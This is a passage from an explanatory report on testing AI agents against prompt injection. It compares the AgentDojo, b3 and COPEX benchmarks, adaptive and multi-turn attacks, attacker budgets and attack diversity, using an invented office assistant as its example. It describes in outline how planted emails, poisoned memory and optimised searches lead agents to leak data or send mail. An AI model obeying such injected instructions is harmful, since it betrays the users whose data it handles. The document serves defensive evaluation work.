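| Models | 10, from 2024 or earlier | 34, up to late 2025 | 9, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Measure | Share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met | Average score from 0 to 1 | Share of trials in which the attack succeeds |
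| Example results | 48% for GPT-4o | 0.20 for Grok 4, 0.59 for Qwen3-32B | 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 81.6% for Grok 4.3 |

The three measures are not interchangeable, so a b3 score of 0.44 and a COPEX rate of 44% don't describe equal risks.

### AgentDojo: a simulated workplace

AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented data, such as an inbox and a calendar, which the agent reads and changes with its tools. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for instance in an email body. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote out the correct tool calls for every user task, which helps testers place the attack in content that the agent will read.

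After each run, a short program compares the environment before and after to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

Simulating whole tasks reveals effects that a list of prompts would miss. In one defence, the agent chooses its tools before it sees any untrusted content and cannot add others later. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the user's task required every tool that the attacker needed. The price-list scenario has the same overlap, since the assistant needs the mail tool to answer appointment requests.

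One travel attack counted as successful only if the agent both booked the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailed the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded, but the agent often did one of the two, so a success rate of zero on a two-part goal can hide real harm.

Critics argue that AgentDojo has become too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed a language model between the tools and the agent to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. The success rate of AgentDojo's attacks against GPT-4o fell from 58% to 0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83% to 74%. They take the 0% rate as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are weak and call for stronger ones. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the tasks in most such benchmarks are static, so a fixed attack template works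 without adapting to what the agent finds. It also recommends examining all of the agent's actions, because checking only the final state can miss harm along the way.

Real office work also includes outside instructions that the assistant ought to follow, such as a customer's request to send a quotation to a new address. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, includes helpful third-party instructions and longer workflows, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would be safe from injection in such a test but would fail at much of its job. AgentDyn's users also leave more to the agent's judgement. *AutoDojo* (2026) classes 12 of the benchmark's 60 user tasks as open about the action to take, 30 as open about the action's parameters and 18 as fully specified.

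### b3: one moment of an agent's work

Building a whole simulated workplace is laborious, and the results mix the model's weaknesses with those of the software around it. Bazinska and colleagues avoid both problems by relying on the fact that a language model keeps no state between calls. On each call, the software sends the model everything it needs, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. A tester can save that text at the point where an attack would arrive, insert the attack and score the model's next output. Bazinska and colleagues call this saved state a threat snapshot.

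Two of the ten snapshots involve email. In Clause AI, a lawyer has searched for precedents on witness testimony, and the software has retrieved a public court filing that contains the attack. The attacker wants the assistant to email protected witness information to an outside address. In CorpConnect Messenger, the attacker is the user and tries to make the assistant send all employees a misleading message in the chief executive's name.

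Each application comes in three versions: one with a minimal system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and, where relevant, more harmless data, and one in which the same model also judges the output. To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues had 947 people play a game against the applications. The players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, from which the researchers selected 210, or 21 per application. They ran each attack five times on all three versions of its application, which makes 3,150 scored outputs per model. The vulnerability score of a model $m$ is the average:

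$$V(m)=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{\ell=1}^{3}\;\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a\in A_i}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}s_k(a,i,\ell)$$

Here $i$ is the application, $\ell$ the version, $A_i$ the set of attacks on that application, and $s_k$ the score of the $k$-th run. A run can receive a partial score. For Clause AI, the score is the average of how closely the recipient and the body of the email match what the attacker wanted, so an email to the right address with entirely wrong content would score about 0.5.

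Anyone who runs the public version of b3 will probably get lower scores, because the researchers withheld their best attacks. The public attacks average 0.18 across models, compared with 0.56 for the 210 in the benchmark.

Enabling a model's reasoning generally improved its security, except in two very small models. Larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models did tend to be more secure, whereas AgentDojo found in 2024 that more capable models were easier to attack. The tested models come from different years, but differences in test design may also contribute. A weak model in AgentDojo can fail to finish a long malicious task because it lacks the ability, and a snapshot that requires only one step gives it fewer chances to fail this way.

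Bazinska and colleagues also checked whether their choice of scenarios affected the ranking of models. They built ten new snapshots with similar entry points but different goals, and had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means identical. When they adapted the attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was 0.57. They conclude that the ten scenarios are representative enough and that attack quality matters more.

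That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. They report that 0.57 is higher than the value for about 90% of random rankings, but with 34 models it would be higher than nearly all of them. The reported percentages fit a comparison of about seven models, too few to establish that the scenarios represent agents in general. Even if the correlation of 0.75 is accurate, neighbouring models could still swap places.

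### Does one weak step set a lower bound?

Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model weak in a single step will also be weak over several. For an attack that needs several steps, they propose taking the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, because the snapshots cover only some of the routes to the attacker's goal.

Other routes do add risk, but for any single route the lowest success rate is an upper bound. Let $p_k$ be the probability that step $k$ succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. Then

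$$P(\text{whole chain})=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

If the office assistant obeys the instruction to look for the price list in 60% of runs and, having found it, sends it in 50% of those runs, the attack succeeds in 30% of all runs. The proposed rule gives 50%, the lower of the two rates. With five steps at 60% each, the attack succeeds in about 8% of runs, but the rule still gives 60%.

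The surrounding software can reduce the risk further, and can eliminate it by blocking mail to outside addresses. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that this software is crucial, and that a snapshot cannot show how likely the system is to retrieve a poisoned document. Their scores are also averages of partial matches over hand-picked attacks, so they aren't probabilities. However, an attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed more often than any single score suggests.

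Snapshots are still an easy way to compare models at the same moment and to find the step that most needs protection. To get a lower bound on how often an attack can succeed, the evaluator has to run the complete attack in the deployment and count how often it works. A stronger attacker could do better than the measured rate.

### COPEX: the same software, different models

COPEX tests agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. In an MCP system, client software assembles the model's context and passes the model's requests to servers, which provide the tools. Birhan and colleagues kept this software, the scenarios and the limit of ten model turns constant and changed only the model. They ran each of the 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, for 3,375 trials.

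The attacks are grouped by entry surface, the part of the system where the attacker first gains influence. The last column of the table leaves out two attack types that succeeded in every trial on every model.

| Entry surface | What the attacker controls | Attack types | Mean success | Without the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model/agent | The user's request and content that feeds into it | 4 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
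| Client | How the client software reads and assembles context | 7 | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Server/tool | Tool descriptions, responses and server behaviour | 11 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Transport | Data and connections in transit | 3 | 71.4% | 57.0% |

One of the two attacks, MCP rebinding, redirects the connection with no trace in the model's input, so no model could have resisted it. The other exploits flaws in the client software. Without these two attacks, transport goes from the most vulnerable surface to the least, and the gap between the highest and lowest surface averages shrinks from 13 points to under 6. COPEX therefore only partly isolates the model's behaviour. Birhan and colleagues caution that the averages describe their selection of attacks and don't show that one surface is harder to secure than another.

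The results for individual attacks are more useful to the building firm than the overall averages. The firm's main worry is indirect injection, which COPEX tests by putting malicious instructions in files. These attacks succeeded in none of the 15 trials on GPT-4.1 and all 15 on GPT-5.5, even though GPT-4.1 has the worse overall average (73.1% against 67.5%). But the 15 trials are only five scenarios run three times each, and GPT-4.1 often followed instructions in tool outputs in Sakib and colleagues' larger test, so the COPEX result doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 resists indirect injection.

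Holding the software constant also makes the test cheap to repeat. Running the main benchmark on all seven hosted models cost a total of $59.75 in usage fees, so a firm could afford to rerun it whenever a provider updates a model. The other two models ran on the researchers' own workstation.

### What short prompts leave out

Many benchmarks use requests of a sentence or two, but an office assistant may have to read a 40-page contract. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long documents on 16 models, all now outdated. They wrote 1,543 instructions that could lead to unsafe answers, paired them with related texts averaging 5,424 words, and compared the answers with and without the texts. GPT-4 Turbo answered safely in 84.3% of cases without the document and 48.3% with it.

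Part of the drop comes from the scoring. With a document, Lu and colleagues counted a case as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the text and with it after. If GPT-4 Turbo's two answers were independent and each safe 84.3% of the time, both would be safe in 71% of cases, so the rule alone can't explain its fall to 48.3%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation lowers 89.9% to 81%, so the rule could explain most of the decline to 77.7%. Some instructions may also be less harmful without the document they refer to.

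LongSafety measures ordinary safety, since its documents contain no planted instructions. It is still a good reason to test the office assistant with full contracts and long email threads, and to vary where the attack appears in them.

Tests can also miss attacks that use an assistant's memory. If an assistant saves notes between sessions, an attacker can plant content in one session that causes harm in a later one. b3 includes a chatbot with a poisoned memory, but the test begins with the attack already stored, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could put it there. The original AgentDojo doesn't cover sessions in which a user gives the agent several tasks without clearing its context. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in such a session, an injection could tell the agent to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs.

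A memory scenario for the building firm needs two sessions. In the first, the attacker sends an email claiming that a supplier has changed its email address, and the tester checks whether the assistant saves the false address. In the second, the manager asks the assistant to send the supplier a price list, and the attack succeeds if the list goes to the attacker. Recording both results shows whether the weakness lies in what the assistant saves or in how it uses its notes.

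Specialised work changes where an attack can enter and what harm it can cause. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a coding agent can encounter malicious instructions in comments, test files, issue reports and build logs, all of which it has to read to do its job. In a hospital, the harm might be a summary that omits an allergy, and a general-purpose judge could easily miss the omission. Someone who knows the field should therefore help write the success condition. Adding a medical or financial setting to a standard attack isn't enough. COPEX's scenarios, for example, span finance, healthcare and education, but the five variants of each attack type keep the same mechanism and security objective.

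### Choosing scenarios that represent real use

A benchmark can run only some combinations of task, entry point and attacker goal, so its average depends on which ones it includes. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so environments with many of both get the most weight. In the original version, the workspace environment supplied 240 of the 629 pairs, or 38%. In version 1.2.1, it supplies 560 of 949, or 59%, according to the counts in *SecOPD* (2026). An agent's overall rate could change between the two versions even if its rate in each environment stayed the same.

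A firm can build better test scenarios from its own records. It can take a few weeks of requests to its assistant, remove personal details, and group the requests by what the assistant reads and which tools it uses. A new product has no such records, so its developers have to estimate what users will ask for from interviews or a small trial. The evaluator then draws test tasks from every group and weights the results by how common each group is.

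Suppose that 80% of the office assistant's requests are for summaries, 15% for replies and 5% for sending documents, and that attacks succeed in 2%, 10% and 40% of these cases respectively (all invented figures). A simple average of the three rates is 17%, but the weighted rate is

$$0.80\times 2\%+0.15\times 10\%+0.05\times 40\%=5.1\%$$

The weighted rate applies to an outsider who sends an email without knowing what the manager will ask the assistant to do. An attacker who can influence the task, perhaps by phoning to request a document, would aim for the 40% case. The evaluator should therefore report each group's rate as well as the average.

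Sampling strictly by frequency would include very few of the rare tasks that could do the most damage, such as sending bank details. It makes sense to oversample these tasks and correct for this when weighting the results. The sample should vary both the user's tasks and the attacker's instructions, since InjecAgent found that the user's task had more influence on whether an attack succeeded. It should also include legitimate emails that look suspicious, because refusing a genuine change of address is a failure too.

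### Keeping the test contained

A realistic test gives an agent working tools, so a mistake in the setup can harm people outside the test. For example, a single email to a real address can disclose a customer's details. Other attacks put the test machine at risk. Birhan and colleagues demonstrate one in which a malicious server reports success while it opens a remote-access connection for the attacker. Without containment, such a test could expose whatever else the machine can reach.

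The building firm should use a test mail server that records messages without delivering them. It should also invent the customers and prices, use passwords that don't give access to anything, and block the test environment's access to the internet. Birhan and colleagues similarly ran their transport attacks in isolated environments against servers they controlled.

Containment shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour or on a filter that reads its messages. COPEX's response scanner, for example, checks what a tool returns only after the tool has acted, so it cannot undo the action. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Someone should also monitor the runs and be able to stop them. These precautions don't weaken the price-list test, because the mail server records exactly what would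 have left the firm.

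## Choosing the attacker and giving it a realistic budget

The price-list scenario specifies what the attacker wants and where the email arrives, but not how hard the attacker tries. A fraudster could send one email to each of 10,000 firms, while a competitor could target this firm for three months through the same entry point. The assistant might stop the fraudster every time and still leak the price list to the competitor. Evaluators therefore write an attacker profile, which states the attacker's position, knowledge, goal, persistence, skill and budget.

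### Writing an attacker profile

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes attackers along four dimensions:

- Position: an external attacker can only plant content that the agent may read. A semi-trusted attacker, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with the models, tools or software that make up the system.
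- Knowledge: a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker also knows the architecture, and a white-box attacker has full access, including the model's weights.
- Goal: the attacker wants to extract private data, change what the agent does, or stop it from working.
- Persistence: the attack is either a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

These dimensions leave out the attacker's resources. Someone who sends 15 emails in an afternoon is neither making a single attempt nor running a long campaign, and an attack that fails with 15 emails may succeed with 500. So the profile also needs a budget, measured in attempts, turns, computation, money or time.

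The attacker's budget should also include skill. For *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) organised a competition in which every entrant had to use the same language model but could write their own software around it. The best attacking program's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than the worst's.

It also helps to record what the attacker learns after each attempt. An outsider who emails the building firm may learn only whether the price list arrives, while an employee who types to the assistant sees every reply. The table gives three invented attacker profiles for the office assistant.

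| | Mass mailer | Patient targeted attacker | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Outsider who can send email | Outsider who poses as a supplier | Employee who may use the assistant |
| Knowledge | Knows that some firms use such assistants | Knows which product the firm uses and rents a copy to practise on | Sees every reply and can ask follow-up questions |
| Goal | Get a false bank account number to customers | Obtain the price list | Obtain bank details from old invoices |
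| Persistence | One email per firm | Three months | A few minutes a day for a month |
| Skill | Copies published attacks | Can run an automated search and revise its results | Follows advice found online |
| Budget | Almost nothing per firm | 20 emails to the firm and $2,000 of practice | 200 typed messages |

Each profile needs a different test. For the mass mailer, the tester can send each of a fixed set of published attacks once. For the targeted attacker, the tester develops attacks on a separate copy of the assistant and then sends the best 20 to the test deployment. For the malicious user, the tester needs to hold conversations of several turns and be free to start a new one after a refusal.

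Chu lists six kinds of actor around an agent: developers, operators, users, other agents, suppliers of components, and whoever writes the content the agent reads. Chu argues that a defence is unsound if it assumes all of them are honest. A small firm can't test every one, but it should record which it left out, such as the outside company that wrote the description of the mail tool. The patient attacker is also a reason to run the two-session memory scenario, because Chu found no benchmark for such attacks among the surveyed papers.

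### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Defence developers usually know the published static attacks and sometimes train on them, so a low success rate may show only that the defence works against those particular texts. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks to get around the defence being tested.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive", and an attacker can fit one, both or neither. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack accordingly. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises the attack.

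An attack can take a lot of effort and still not be adaptive. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which researchers optimised attack texts against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then sent the same texts with the defence switched on. The paper calls this setting non-adaptive because the attack is tailored to the model but not to the defence.

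In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent. Three of the defences detect suspicious content, four change the text the model receives (for instance by repeating the user's request after it), and one retrains the model. InjecAgent's ordinary attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against an undefended agent built on Vicuna-7B, and retraining cut this to 12%. The researchers then used GCG and related searches to add text to each planted instruction, targeting the agent and the defence together, and every defence failed in more than half of the cases.

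One trained detector flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks but only 1% of the attacks adapted to both the detector and the Vicuna agent.

This attacker had full access to the weights of the agent and the defence, which an outsider emailing the building firm wouldn't have. Both agents used small, old models, and only six of the defences could be applied to the second, built on Llama 3 8B. Ordinary attacks on that agent succeeded in 9% of cases without any defence. The optimised text was a better attack, so a rate above 50% with a defence doesn't mean that the defence made things worse. Without running the same search against the undefended agents, nobody can tell how much protection each defence still gave.

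### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere made a broader attempt in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacking 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups: special prompts, training against known attacks, filters, and checks that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

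All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to choose better words. They found it unreliable and used it against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In each session the attacker had five rounds to improve its text, and the researchers ran 32 sessions per case.
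- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attacks and has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, write variations on the best ones. A second model gives each attempt a score from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no wouldn't show the search whether it was getting closer.
- Human red-teaming has people do the same work by hand.

Against most of the defences, at least one of these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% under AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% under the evolutionary search. Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model against jailbreaks, failed in every case.

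The detailed results vary more than the headline result. This table compares one static attack with the evolutionary search on a selection from 80 AgentDojo cases. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

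| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static results alone would badly mislead a buyer into concluding that GPT-5 Mini needs no defence and that PIGuard and MELON make Gemini completely safe.

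But some defences still helped against the search attack. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, yet one of these, Spotlighting, reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would raise the rates on this model, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard gave some protection on both models, though it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

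MELON also shows why the profile should state what the attacker knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence and 95% when it had a full description. An employee of the building firm might learn such details from a colleague in IT, but a mass mailer wouldn't try to.

The study left out defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, like the one in AgentDojo that chooses its tools first, because most of the selected attacks would certainly have failed against them. A stronger search adds little against such a design, so the tester should instead look for tasks where the agent must choose its next action based on what it has read.

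### People against automated search

To collect human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The organisers then compared the participants with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both attempted.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. These results suggest that a crowd finds attacks that one search misses, and that one search is roughly as good as one capable person.

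The organisers also published success rates per submission, which are far lower. On one challenge, for example, 14.3% of submissions succeeded against Grok 4 without a defence. These rates are a poor measure of security because they mix experts with beginners, and because participants could earn more points by shortening an attack that already worked. Some defended agents have higher rates than undefended ones. Other entries are 0.0%, including two for GPT-5, although the organisers report that participants beat every challenge. Both can be true only if fewer than about 1 in 2,000 submissions succeeded, which rounds to 0.0%.

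A small firm should use both methods if it can. It can rerun an automated search after every update, and someone who knows the business can think of a pretext that a general-purpose search might not try, such as a supplier asking for last year's prices to settle a dispute.

### Attempts and turns

An attacker with several attempts may start a fresh session each time or continue a conversation in which the model retains the earlier messages. Jain and colleagues mainly tested fresh sessions. In each of their 945 "battles", an attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses, but the defender retained nothing from previous rounds.

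The tests covered 21 scenarios, such as a paper review in which the attacker tries to get a paper accepted. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, it reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. The rates were still rising when the tests ended, so longer tests could have produced higher ones.

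The study's design partly explains the contrast. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour attacks that succeed over several rounds, so an ordinary set of scenarios might show more first-round successes and a smaller increase. The scenarios also ran without tools, and the researchers checked only the text of the response.

The later rounds helped because the attacker learned from earlier ones, not just because it tried more often. In a separate experiment with 15 attempts each, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker without this history won none. Because the attacker learns, its attempts aren't independent, which affects how an evaluator should calculate success rates for repeated attacks.

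The defender did better when it had a memory of earlier rounds. The same attacker won 17 of 54 battles against it, compared with 31 of 54 against a defender that started fresh each time. The defender with a memory may have detected a pattern in the attempts. The tester should still let the malicious user in the building firm start fresh sessions, because an employee can close a chat and open another.

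A multi-turn conversation can also help the attacker. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of the single prompts and 11.2% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

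The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.9%. The older Nova Lite's rate was 34.7 points lower in multi-turn attacks than in single-turn ones. The highest and lowest rates in the study imply that it failed on at least 42% of single prompts and at most 31% of multi-turn attacks, so it went from clearly worse than Gemini 3 Pro to clearly better.

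Extra turns can't really have made Nova Lite safer, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after the first message. The single prompts used tactics such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacks used tactics such as role-play and reframed refusals, so the gap between the two rates reflects the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns. The multi-turn sample is also smaller than it looks, since the 6,986 attacks come from 1,456 conversations.

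Conley and Chang tested models without a product's own prompts or filters, so their rates don't apply to the office assistant. Their study is more useful as evidence that a buyer needs both kinds of test. They suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which eight of the 15 models did. They also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by 44.8 points, so the tester should record that setting along with the model's version.

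### Risk as a curve over computation

A success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much work the attacker did. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks two models to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other refuses nine times before complying, but after ten attempts both have a success rate of 100%.

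Their solution borrows an idea from older security work, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. They measure the effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and plot risk against it. Suppose that the attacker may make at most $k$ attempts in each of $N$ trials, and let $s_i$ be the attempt on which trial $i$ first succeeds, or infinity if it never does. The risk is the share of trials that succeed within the limit:

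$$R(k)=\frac{\text{number of trials with } s_i\le k}{N}$$

The average computation per trial is

$$C(k)=\frac{C_1(k)+\dots+C_N(k)}{N},\qquad C_i(k)=c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{\min(k,\,s_i)}$$

where $C_i(k)$ is the computation for trial $i$ and $c_t$ is the computation that attempt $t$ uses. A trial that succeeds stops using computation. Each value of $k$ gives one point on the curve, with computation on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical one. The curve shows a reader with any particular attacker in mind how much risk that attacker's budget buys.

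Ehghaghi and colleagues compared models by the amount of computation at which half of the attacks had succeeded. They tested ten small open models, with at most ten queries per trial. The table gives some of their results on HarmBench, in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets. The template attack disguises the request by placing it in a randomly chosen ready-made prompt.

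| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
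| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Sophisticated attacks are often less efficient than simple ones. Against the final version of Tulu 3, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as the templates to reach a 50% success rate, and it succeeded less often after ten queries. An evaluator who tests only with GCG because it seems the most advanced method would overestimate how much computation an attack needs.

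Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and became easier to attack with later training. Developers normally release the final version, so they should test that version rather than rely on results from an earlier stage.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that safety training (SafeRL) raises the overall cost of an attack. This is true of PAIR and the templates, but the table shows the opposite for GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Within a single model, the cost also varies up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category that costs much less to attack.

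GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed in half of its attacks on Qwen2.5 when the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of that increase comes from running the larger model, which takes about 14 times as much computation per query. The larger model did resist somewhat better, since GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

The absolute numbers also seem too low. By the researchers' formula, one call to their 8-billion-parameter judge on about 2,000 tokens should take roughly 32 trillion FLOPs, which is more than the total given for many whole attacks. Comparisons across models and attacks are therefore safer to use than the absolute numbers.

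An evaluator can draw the same kind of curve with a different horizontal axis. The patient attacker in the example has plenty of computing power but few chances to contact the firm, since every suspicious email might alert someone. A useful curve for this attacker would show the chance that the firm loses the price list after one, five and 20 emails. For the mass mailer, the axis could be cost per firm.

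### Many successes can be one attack

An automated attacker with a large budget can produce thousands of successful attacks, but they may all exploit the same weakness. He et al. found signs of this in RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attack tools that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Companies use such tools to collect successful attacks, then retrain their agents to resist them.

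Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 new pairs with three attacks that weren't used in the retraining. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and with two retraining methods. They also added their own tool, PIPETTE, which is rewarded for finding new strategies. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three attacks worked on, so lower is better.

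| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, yet training on its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. This is probably because a tool that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps reusing it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these mostly measure differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool satisfied its variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

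To check this, He and colleagues had a language model identify the strategy behind each attack. They then measured how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the early stages.

The evidence that repetition caused the weaker defence is suggestive at best. Three of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two pairs out of 40. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them, and that nobody has checked the strategy scores against human judgement. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either rival, which could partly explain its better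 results. He and colleagues call the lack of coverage only a likely cause.

Even so, the number of successful attacks is a weak measure of how thorough a test was. If 300 emails got the price list out of the office assistant and 290 of them posed as a notice that the task was complete, the tester has found one serious weakness and perhaps a few others. The report should group the successes by strategy and give the number of groups as well as the total.

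Few tools yet report how diverse their attack techniques are. *AutoPI* (2026) does, and notes that most earlier prompt-injection attackers optimise success and efficiency without explicitly aiming for diversity. It adds that the process for testing Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that no coverage figures are public.

Using several different attackers is a simple way to get more variety. Jain and colleagues found that their three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three together also had three times as many battles, and Jain and colleagues didn't test the best attacker with the same total budget.

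### How strong the attacker should be

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to test whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have limited budgets and choose targets worth the effort. On this view, a defender can succeed without perfect security by making attacks too expensive. Each position suits a different question. A researcher who claims that a defence stops prompt injection should test it against the strongest attack available, while a firm deciding whether to switch on an assistant needs to know about the attackers it is likely to meet.

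Although the strong attacks were called "unlimited", the successful ones typically took few enough queries for a patient attacker to run. When the evolutionary search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110.

Such an attacker might lack feedback. The search had access to the agent's output after every attempt and, against filters, to the filter's confidence score. A stranger emailing the building firm sees neither. Renting the same assistant and practising on it would solve part of this problem. Jain and colleagues measured how well such attacks transfer by replaying successful sequences of inputs unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against a different model. So an attacker who knows which model the firm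 uses has a large advantage, although a rented copy wouldn't contain the firm's prompts and data.

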